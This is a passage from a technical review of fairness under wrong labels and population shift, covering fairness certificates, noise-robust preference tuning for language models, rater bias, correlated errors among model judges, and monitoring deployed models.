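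There is little evidence from real data that any method both protects the worst-served group and tolerates wrong labels. Oh and colleagues tested END on measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, which contain natural errors because laboratories work under different conditions. On one dataset, the worst group's mean squared error was 0.860 with ordinary training, 1.196 when the researchers repeated the highest-loss examples, and 0.785 with END. The gain from END is smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary training.

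These papers don't test errors that fall mainly on the worst-served group and run in one direction, as they may in medicine. Oh and colleagues flipped labels at random, and Piratla and colleagues put the errors in a large group. If doctors record most of group B's faint tumours as healthy, a model will learn to confidently predict "healthy" for these patients. The wrong labels will then have low loss and low uncertainty, and the few patients whose tumours were correctly recorded will look like the mistakes, so DORO might discard them. In *Fault Lines*, where noise of this kind affected one racial group, a version of group DRO developed some of the largest fairness gaps in the experiment.

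Last-layer retraining might tolerate wrong labels better, because it needs correct labels only for its small balanced dataset. A hospital could have specialists re-examine a few hundred patients from each group and retrain the last layer on their findings. This would work only if the earlier layers had learned to detect faint tumours despite training on mostly wrong labels. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that networks learn useful features from data with misleading backgrounds, but did not test data with wrong labels.

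## Can fairness be guaranteed in advance for a population not yet seen?

A fairness certificate applies the worst-case approach of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to the gap between groups. It states that in every population within a stated distance of the training data, the gap will stay below a stated limit, with a stated probability. For a training population $D$, a distance $\delta$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the claim is

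$$\max_{Q:\ \text{dist}(Q,D)\,\le\,\delta}\ \text{gap}(f;Q)\ \le\ \varepsilon \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\sigma.$$

The probability $\sigma$ refers to the randomness of the sample. If it is 5%, the method will certify a model that breaks the limit for at most one sample in 20. $\sigma$ does not measure how likely the future population is to lie within the distance.

### When a change in ethnic mix creates a gap between the sexes

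Suppose a lender approves 60% of women in ethnic group 1, 40% of women in ethnic group 2, and 50% of men in both groups. The gap in approval rates between men and women then depends on the ethnic mix of the female applicants.

| Share of applicants in ethnic group 1 | Women approved | Men approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 54% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 56% | 50% | 6 |
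| 100% | 60% | 50% | 10 |

Demographic shift does not affect a fairness measure when only the groups being compared change in size. Here the test compares women with men, but the ethnic groups within each sex change in size. If $w$ is the share of applicants in ethnic group 1, the gap in approval rates between women and men is $|0.2w-0.1|$, which is at most five percentage points when $w$ is between 25% and 75%. A lender that knew the four approval rates exactly could guarantee that limit for any mix in this range, but in practice it has only estimates.

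### Shifty

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, a family of training algorithms that allow for the error in such estimates.

1. The developer sets the largest acceptable gap, the acceptable risk of a false guarantee and the shifts to guard against. These can be one known new mix or a range for each group's share.
2. Shifty splits the data in two and uses one part to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass the fairness test.
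3. On the other part, it calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap under the worst allowed mix. Fresh data matter here because a model can look fair on the records that helped to select it.
4. If the upper limit is below the acceptable gap, Shifty returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the lender accepts a gap of up to five points and allows the share of ethnic group 1 to be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a range in which the true worst gap is four points. With 500 test records for each combination of sex and ethnicity, and measured rates equal to the true ones, the 95% upper limit on the gap would be about eight points, so Shifty would reject the model. With 10,000 records for each combination, the upper limit would fall to about 4.9 points and the model would pass. If the lender widened the range to 80%, more data would not help, because the true gap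 there exceeds five points.

Giguere and colleagues reported that Shifty loses no accuracy if it has enough data. Two teams repeated the experiments, which used the census income data and a Brazilian dataset. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, confirmed the fairness guarantee but could not confirm the claim about accuracy. Shifty and the competing methods were hard to compare because they used different classifiers and optimization procedures.

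Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues also tried a new dataset and another type of classifier in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”* (2023). According to their code repository, Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than other fairness methods. They did not find enough evidence that more training data stops Shifty from returning "no solution found".

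### Bounds on how much a gap can grow

Shifty trains a new model, while Chen and colleagues calculate how unfair an existing model could become, using a separate formula for each kind of shift.

**Prevalence shift.** Suppose prevalence in groups A and B can change by at most $B_A$ and $B_B$. The new gap in demographic parity is then at most

$$\text{old gap} + B_A\,|\text{TPR}_A-\text{FPR}_A| + B_B\,|\text{TPR}_B-\text{FPR}_B|.$$

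In the hospital example, TPR minus FPR is 0.70 in both groups. If prevalence can change by up to five points in each group, the gap can reach seven points, which happens when prevalence rises by five points in one group and falls by five in the other. The bound ignores the direction of the changes, so it also allows a seven-point gap when prevalence rises by five points in both groups, even though equal rises preserve parity in this example.

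**Covariate shift.** Let $\omega_g(x)$ be the number of times more common people with features $x$ are in group $g$ after the shift than before. If $\beta_g$ is the group's old positive prediction rate, the new gap is at most

$$\text{old gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\text{Var}(\omega_g)}.$$

In the earlier covariate shift example, the share of group B with strong symptoms fell from 24% to 12%. The variance of $\omega_B$ is 0.079, so the formula gives a bound of 12 points. This equals the gap that appeared, because the model used only the feature that changed. Suppose instead that symptoms stay the same but the share of B aged over 50 rises from 50% to 80%, and that age has no relation to symptoms. The model's predictions would not change, but the formula would allow a gap of 26 points. A bound for covariate shift can therefore be very loose when a population changes in features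 the model does not use.

Chen and colleagues tested the formulas on their census data, using models that predicted income above $50,000 with separate thresholds for women and men. For models trained in 2014 and used in the same state in 2018, the prevalence formula overestimated the growth of the gap but gave the right order of magnitude. In California and Texas, both the bound and the actual change stayed within about six points. For models moved between states, the covariate formula for demographic parity was useful only at some thresholds. The corresponding bound for equalized odds overestimated the gap, but by less for more accurate models.

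These tests used both the old and the new data, so the size of each shift was known. A developer working in advance would have to guess it. The formulas also can't simply be added together when both kinds of shift happen at once. Chen and colleagues note that this would require information about a population that has undergone one shift but not the other.

### Certificates based on how far people would have to move

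Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use a certificate that covers every population within a distance $\delta$ of the sample and does not depend on a formula for one kind of shift. They use Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average change in people's features that would turn one population into the other.

A small change in features can alter a decision only for people close to the boundary between approval and refusal. The smallest changes that widen a gap in B's disfavour therefore move B's barely approved applicants below the boundary and A's barely refused applicants above it. An algorithm called DRUNE finds the worst-case population this way.

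1. For each person, it calculates how far their features would have to move to reverse the model's decision.
2. It keeps the people whose reversal would widen the gap, and divides the effect of each reversal by its cost.
3. It reverses decisions in order, starting with the largest effect for the cost, until the total movement allowed by $\delta$ runs out. The last reversal can be partial.
4. It adds the result to the measured gap, then repeats the calculation in the opposite direction.

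Suppose a bank approves half of the 80 applicants in A and half of the 20 in B. The certificate allows an average movement of 0.01 per person, or 1.0 in total. The four approved applicants in B nearest the boundary are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 away, and no refused applicant in A is closer than 0.2. Reversing one decision changes B's approval rate by five points and A's by only 1.25, so DRUNE uses the whole allowance on B. Reversing all four approvals produces a worst-case gap of 20 points.

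Fairness is therefore hard to certify for small minorities. Ehyaei and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition for the case where nobody may move further than $\delta$. For demographic parity, the condition takes the measured gap and adds the share of people within $\delta$ of the decision boundary, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 1% of people are that close, this adds two percentage points when the groups are equal in size and ten when the minority is 10% of the population.

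The certificate covers only shifts that leave each person's group and label unchanged, so every population it covers has the same group sizes and the same prevalence in each group as the sample. Asiaee and Aryan proved that equalized odds still holds after a prevalence shift, but a hospital with a valid certificate for demographic parity could lose parity if the disease became more common in one group.

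Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that, with enough records, the worst case calculated from a sample is very likely at least as large as the gap in the population the sample came from. To cover shifts of size $\delta$ away from that population, the developer has to enlarge the distance by $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records. The theorem establishes that a suitable constant $\alpha$ exists but doesn't give its value for a given dataset.

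They tested DRUNE on applications for home equity credit. In each of 10,000 rounds, they trained a support vector machine on 1,000 records, calculated its worst-case gap for $\delta=0.01$, and compared this with its gap on the full dataset. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as the theorem predicts. But the samples came from the full dataset, so the experiment tests protection against sampling error, not against a new population. Sampling error is still a problem, because across eight datasets the measured fairness of a single unchanged model often varied widely between samples of 1,000 records.

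### Keeping the approval rate steady

Taturyan and colleagues define fairness itself as stability when the population changes. In their example, a model gives positive predictions to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. If group 1 makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the overall positive rate is

$$0.8\,(1-\pi)+0.4\,\pi = 0.8-0.4\,\pi.$$

The slope of this line is the demographic parity gap, 40 points. If a model satisfies parity, the line is flat, so its overall rate does not depend on the group sizes. The same holds for equal opportunity when the line plots the overall true positive rate (TPR) against group 1's share of the truly positive people.

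Their training method, STABLE, goes further by trying to keep the overall rate near a chosen target. It trains 30 logistic regression models on the same records, weighting the records differently for each model to imitate a different mix of groups. It then combines the models to minimize loss while limiting the average squared distance $d$ between the overall rate and the target across many mixes. The combination can include models that give everyone the same answer, so a solution always exists, but it may ignore the applicants' features.

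The guarantee covers every mix in the chosen range at once. Apart from sampling error, the distance from the target is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\left(1+\frac{|\pi-\bar\pi|}{s}\right),$$

where $\bar\pi$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the mixes used in training. For mixes spread evenly between 10% and 90% and $\sqrt d=0.02$, the rate stays within two points of the target at an even mix and within 5.5 points at either end.

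On the census income and COMPAS data, STABLE kept the rate closer to the target than the other methods in every setting, but it lost more accuracy than they did when enforcing demographic parity on the census data. Taturyan and colleagues also trained models on data from California and tested them on data from 11 other states. STABLE again stayed closest to the target, while two standard fairness methods fell below it in states with a larger share of White residents. STABLE's rate still varied somewhat between states, because they differ in more than racial mix.

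The guarantee assumes that the makeup of each group stays the same. The lender in the sex and ethnicity example satisfies parity between women and men when the ethnic mix is even, so a change in the share of women would not affect its overall approval rate. The six-point gap would still appear if the ethnic mix became 80:20.

### Why a little randomness can help

Fairness constraints can also make accuracy fragile. Without them, a small amount of corrupted data reduces the accuracy of the best classifier at most slightly. Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* that the loss can be large for the best fair classifier if it is deterministic, meaning it always gives people with the same features the same answer.

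In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 people, and in each group the 50 people with a certain feature are positive and the rest are negative. Marking as positive everyone who has the feature is perfectly accurate and satisfies demographic parity exactly. Now someone corrupts one record, so that A appears to have 51 people with the feature and 49 without. A deterministic classifier can mark 0%, 49%, 51% or 100% of A as positive, and 0%, 50% or 100% of B. Exact parity on the corrupted data therefore requires marking either no one or everyone as positive.

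| Classifier | Marked in A | Marked in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fair one before the corruption | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best deterministic fair one afterwards | 100% | 100% | 50.5% |
| Best randomized fair one afterwards | 50% | 50% | 99.5% |

The randomized classifier marks each of the 51 people in A with probability 50/51, which restores parity but causes one expected error. Allowing a five-point gap would only create the same problem at a different threshold. Rates of 55% and 50% would pass, but one more corrupted record in A would make the same rule fail.

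Agarwal and colleagues prove that the accuracy of the best randomized classifier is robust to such corruption under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates. The classifier needs to randomize for at most one kind of person. Two people of that kind with identical records could still get different decisions, which a lender might find hard to defend.

Randomization matters most when features are coarse. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that the best fair classifier may have to randomize when a block of people lies exactly on the decision boundary. If scores vary smoothly, a tiny change in the threshold has the same effect. The result also concerns the accuracy of the best classifier for the corrupted data, and it doesn't guarantee that a model already in use will stay fair.

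### Who chooses the distance?

The distance a certificate covers limits its usefulness, and the developer usually chooses that distance. Smaller distances are easier to certify, so a developer under pressure to pass has a reason to choose a small one.

Some distances between populations are easier to check than others. A regulator can compare a range of ethnic shares with census forecasts, but a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 has no everyday meaning and depends on the units. If income is the only feature, 0.01 means an average change of $10 when income is in thousands of dollars and one cent when it is in dollars.

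The type of distance matters too, because two certificates with the same $\delta$ may cover quite different populations if they measure distance differently. Suppose every applicant's income rises by $1. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new populations is small, but the total variation distance, the measure used earlier for wrong group records, could be at or near its maximum, because few or no people may have exactly the same income as anyone did before. If 1% of applicants become millionaires, total variation distance is only 0.01 but Wasserstein distance is large. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) converts a uniform change in features into both Wasserstein distance and Hellinger distance, which, like total variation, ignores how far people move.

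### What wrong labels do to a certificate

Ehyaei and colleagues describe their infinite cost for changing a label as absolute trust in the labels. If the labels are wrong, a mathematically correct certificate can still fail to guarantee fairness. In the earlier example of parity only in the records, the measured TPR was 50% in both groups, but the true TPRs were 50% and 67%. A certificate could limit the measured gap to a few points in every nearby population, even though the true gap was already 17 points in the original one. Shifty's test on separate data would not catch this, because those records contain the same errors.

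A certificate could allow for wrong labels, but its limit on the gap would rise quickly. In the hospital example, each group has 200 recorded positives among 1,000 people, and the model marks 160 of them. If up to 2% of labels are wrong, that is up to 20 people in each group. If 20 unmarked people with positive records in one group are healthy, that group's true TPR is 160/180, or 0.89. If 20 unmarked people with negative records in the other group are sick, its true TPR is 160/220, or 0.73. The true gap between A and B could therefore be 16 points even if the population has not changed.

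Certificates for demographic parity avoid this problem because the measure does not use labels, but they still need correct group records. When one person in five is recorded in the wrong group, as in an earlier example, a true gap of ten points is measured as six, and a certificate would be based on the smaller gap.

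## Does the same problem arise when language models learn from human ratings?

Flipped ratings damage language models much as wrong labels damage classifiers. But a loan was either repaid or not, even if the lender recorded it wrongly, whereas chatbots learn from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and for many questions there is no correct choice. A method that treats every minority rating as an error can therefore discard the real preferences of some raters along with the mistakes.

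### How a rating becomes a label

Developers first train a language model to predict text and to imitate good answers. They then show people a question with two answers and record which one each person prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these records to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score $r$. The usual formula links scores to preferences:

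$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula without a reward model. It scores an answer based on how much more likely the tuned model is to write it than the original model was. Both methods minimize the logarithmic loss, with the recorded ranking of the two answers as the label.

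### Error and disagreement

A rater can click the wrong button or overlook a false statement. The same person may also judge differently under different working conditions, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues. Raters can also disagree without making a mistake, for example, when one wants a short answer and another a detailed one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the unwanted variation "noise" and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences "signal".

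Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two preference datasets in which several raters compared each pair of answers. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and looked for causes of the disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

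| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous question | 20% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish raters' mistakes from real differences in preference. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, compared with the usual 60% to 75%. If every pair had one right answer and raters made independent mistakes, 80% agreement would mean each rater was wrong about 11% of the time. But raters who never made a mistake would also agree 80% of the time if their preferences split evenly on 40% of the pairs and they agreed on the rest.

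Published noise rates have the same ambiguity. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected estimates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers on one set of questions. These figures measure how often workers disagreed with a reference, such as an expert's preference, so they include some real differences of taste as well as mistakes.

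Reward models usually learn from the majority vote, which hides disagreement among raters. On HelpSteer2, one such model predicted a gap of 1.57 points (on a five-point scale) between the two answers when raters agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict a distribution of scores, and these models were better at identifying pairs on which raters disagreed.

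### Do groups of raters differ?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to questions related to gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model for ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not a distance on the scale. Agreement about toxicity was low within every group the researchers checked (0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a rater's sex, race or politics is a poor guide to how that person will rate a particular answer.

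Other studies have mixed results on whether demographic groups disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that groups differed over how a chatbot should respond to misinformation, such as whether to redirect the user gently or refuse. But in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), where ten people judged each everyday scenario, ratings were stable across the demographic groups it recorded. Most of those raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

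Ali and colleagues also tuned separate models on each group's ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models tuned on men's. This difference is small compared with the 0.242 drop in toxicity from tuning on everybody's ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the scores, and a judge with different standards might have ranked the models differently.

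The way the researchers combined ratings mattered more. Averaging the ratings for each answer lowered toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating separate, while a majority vote lowered it by only 0.158. Using only unanimous ratings lowered it by 0.039, probably because raters were unanimous on so few answers.

### African American English

The best-known case of biased ratings predates today's chatbots. In 2019, Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that widely used datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on these data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Raters became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

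A follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), linked toxicity labels to raters' beliefs. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Adding more raters with the same beliefs would not remove this bias.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for the same bias. They took 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used a program to translate them into African American English. After translation, the models picked the preferred answer four percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave higher scores to the original answers than to the translated ones.

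Awkward translation may explain part of that penalty. When Mire and colleagues tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, only six models favoured mainstream English, and nine significantly favoured African American English. This test is also imperfect, because the models had to score each text without a question.

A reward model that performs well in general can still be biased. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and occupation. These tendencies could cancel out, leaving an overall bias score near zero. Across 24 models, scores on a standard benchmark correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but, if anything, negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). *Reward Model Perspectives*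 (2025) found that reward models consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others', although the choice of model made more difference than the group.

### How much damage do flipped preferences do?

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for true preferences, so they knew which labels were wrong. They flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels and tuned a small language model on them. They then measured its win rate, the share of questions on which its answer beat the original model's.

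Below 30% noise, raising the noise rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse when the labels were completely random. The researchers tried three kinds of noise: labels flipped at random, labels flipped more often when the answers were close in quality, and labels flipped because the scorer was imprecise. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate, but none concentrated the errors on one group of raters or one kind of text.

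### Correcting for flips

If the developer knows that a share $e$ of the preferences are flipped at random, the loss can compensate. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

$$\tilde L = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{recorded order}) - e\,L(\text{reverse order})}{1-2e}.$$

This is the loss correction described earlier for classifiers, with both noise rates set to $e$. Suppose $e$ is 0.2 and the model gives an 80% probability to the truly better answer. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label ranks the two answers correctly and 1.61 if it reverses them.

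| Recorded order | How often | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | $(0.8 \times 0.22 - 0.2 \times 1.61)/0.6 = -0.24$ |
| Flipped | 20% | $(0.8 \times 1.61 - 0.2 \times 0.22)/0.6 = 2.07$ |

The average is $0.8 \times (-0.24) + 0.2 \times 2.07 = 0.22$, the loss on correct labels. Without the correction it would be 0.50.

The correction needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data, which is 2.8 times at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. It can also be unstable, because the corrected loss for a single pair has no lower limit. A model large enough to memorize its training pairs could keep reducing the loss by pushing its predicted probability for the recorded order closer to 1, even where that order is wrong.

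In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, researchers flipped 40% of the preferences at random. The corrected method (rDPO) received an average reward of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO.

Developers rarely know the rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss called UDPO, which still works in theory if the developer sets the rate too high. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded order, the loss is

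$$-\log\big(p + a(1-p)\big), \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

With $e = 0.2$, this is at most 1.39, so it limits the influence of pairs that the model strongly disagrees with, as the robust losses described earlier do. The table shows win rates for a model with three billion parameters, with GPT-5 as the judge. Dr.DPO is an earlier method designed to tolerate noise.

| Method | Dialogue: 0%, 20% and 40% flipped | Summaries: 0%, 20% and 40% flipped |
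|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| rDPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

All the corrections beat DPO even when the researchers flipped no labels, probably because the original data already contained errors. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct. When *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped preferences so that shorter answers tended to win, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO once 20% or more of the labels were wrong.

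These corrections also treat a minority preference as a mistake. Suppose 65% of raters sincerely prefer answer A and 35% prefer B. With $e = 0.2$, rDPO trains the model as if $(0.65 - 0.2)/0.6$, or 75%, of people preferred A. UDPO with $e = 0.4$ pushes the model towards certainty that A is better. Setting the rate too high is safe only if each pair has one right answer, as Wang and colleagues assume.

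*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the recorded preference for each pair of answers is flipped. The estimate depends on the answers' length, how unlikely the text is under the model and the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If the probability exceeds one half, training reverses the recorded preference. This suits errors that depend on the text, but if African American English is unlikely under the model, the method might treat ratings of such text as less reliable. The win rates and average rewards in these experiments cannot show whether a method does this, because they combine different groups' preferences.

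### Training for the worst-served raters

Group DRO can be adapted to raters. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimizes a blend of the average loss and the loss of the worst-served group:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g,$$

where $\mu_g$ is the weight of group $g$ and $\chi$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a majority with 80% of the weight has a loss of 0.3 and a minority with 20% has a loss of 0.7. With $\chi = 0.5$, the blend is $0.5 \times 0.38 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.54$, and the minority's share of the influence on training rises from 20% to 60%.

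Disagreement within a group keeps its loss high, just as wrong labels do. If 90% of one group and 70% of another prefer the same answer to each question, a model that predicts both percentages exactly still has losses of 0.33 and 0.61. Training would keep favouring the second group although the model already serves it as well as possible. If two groups want opposite answers, a single model can at best compromise between them.

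Another approach is to weight raters so that their mix matches the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) does this with a representative panel. If 80% of raters are men and the panel is half women, each woman's rating counts 2.5 times and each man's 0.625 times. These weights cannot drift towards a group with noisy labels, and neither can the equal group weights discussed earlier.

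Both approaches require information about who the raters are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people to their profiles, but many preference datasets lack this information. There is little evidence on whether either approach makes a chatbot more useful to the groups it is meant to help. Ali and colleagues tuned models on different groups' ratings, but a language model, rather than members of those groups, judged the results.

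### Ratings from other models

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper and more consistent. In *TaP*, models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but agreement shows accuracy only if their mistakes are independent. If three raters are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

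Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much language models' errors overlap. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right about 92% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4.

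Voting did not always help. On a set of safety preferences, those three models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on general questions, the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three strongest models alone.

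*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different kind of automated judge repeated many of the language models' mistakes. Training on automated ratings can pass one model's errors to the next, as in the model collapse described earlier.

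Language models used as raters can share people's social biases. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on matched texts in standard and African American English, with about 144,000 responses in total. The models reproduced racial stereotypes, so replacing human raters with models does not by itself solve the problem that Sap and colleagues found in 2019.

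Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that judges share. This set can reveal a bias against a dialect only if it includes texts in that dialect, labeled by people who understand the dialect.

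## How is a deployed model checked as its data change?

A company can collect new ratings of its chatbot at any time, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a hospital may never learn whether an untested patient was sick. Until outcomes are known, the people running a model can watch only its inputs and predictions. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital monitoring system that logs the inputs, outputs and model version for every scan, along with what the clinician did, and continuously recalculates fairness measures.

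Inputs can change without doing harm. If a hospital starts to see more men in their thirties, and its model works equally well for men of all ages, an alarm would waste the hospital's time. Unlabelled records can show how common a disease has become, but only if the change is a pure prevalence shift.

### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DriftFair*, try to identify the changes that make a model less fair.

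1. They sort the model's predictions on the original data into correct ones, false positives and false negatives. A decision tree then finds the kinds of people for whom the model is often wrong. If a protected attribute such as sex helps to define one of these kinds, they treat it as a region where unfairness is likely.
2. They compare the share of people in such regions before and after the shift, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$. They also compare a fairness score $F$, which is higher when the groups are more equal. The change is harmless if, for a small tolerance $\delta$,

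$$\pi_{\text{new}} \le \pi_{\text{old}} + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad F_{\text{new}} + \delta \ge F_{\text{old}}.$$

3. If either quantity gets worse by more than a second, larger tolerance, they generate synthetic records for the problem regions and retrain the model.

Suppose a model finds 80% of sick men, 80% of sick women under 70, and 50% of sick women over 70. If 10% of the sick women are over 70, the TPR for women is 77%. If that share rises to 40%, the TPR for women falls to 68%, and the gap between the sexes grows from 3 to 12 points. The first condition would detect this without any new labels. But it assumes the model still makes mistakes on the same kinds of people, so it would miss a new strain of the disease with different symptoms. The second condition would detect the new strain only once the true outcomes were known, unless the fairness measure is demographic parity.

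The experiments give little evidence that the retraining helps. Hulcelle and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a family owns or rents its home, then applied it to other states. Retraining raised the equal opportunity score from 0.989 to 0.990 and left accuracy unchanged. The census scores were already high, so there was little room for improvement. On the COMPAS re-arrest data, no score changed by more than 0.02, and one got worse by that much. Some of the "harmful" regions were also tiny, such as the one the method found in Florida, which contained three records.

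### How often to retrain

Retraining on a fixed schedule avoids the need to detect harmful shifts, but each new model requires computing, testing and approval. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on about 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans made before 2010 and applied each policy over the loans made from 2010 to 2018. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities to match recent default rates without changing how borrowers rank by risk.

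| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train once | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Act only when the data have changed enough | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The last policy measures how far the features have moved from those of recent years. It does nothing after a small change, recalibrates after a moderate one if the probabilities have become inaccurate, and retrains after a large one. In nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice. It cost 73% less than yearly retraining and kept about three fifths of the gain in AUC.

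Rahman and Tabassum assumed the costs rather than measuring them, setting retraining at 5 units and recalibration at 1. The three actions therefore add up to 7, and the other 5 units in the total are probably the model's first training, which they did not count for the "train once" policy. They also chose the thresholds for action using the same nine years on which they judged the policy, so a lender that had to choose in advance would probably do worse. The simulation updates each year's model using the previous year's outcomes, although many loans run for several years.

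The study did not measure gaps between groups, which Rahman and Tabassum list among its limitations. The two-point loss in AUC could therefore have fallen evenly on all borrowers or mainly on one group.

### How many people an audit needs

When outcomes do arrive, an auditor still needs enough of them. Suppose the true TPR is 0.80 in group A and 0.75 in group B. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of truly sick people it needs in each group is

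$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.80\times0.20 + 0.75\times0.25\big)}{(0.80-0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}090,$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At a prevalence of 20%, the hospital would have to establish the true condition of about 5,450 people in each group. This is over four times the number needed to measure a single TPR to within five points, partly because both groups' rates are uncertain and partly because an 80% chance of detection requires a wider margin.

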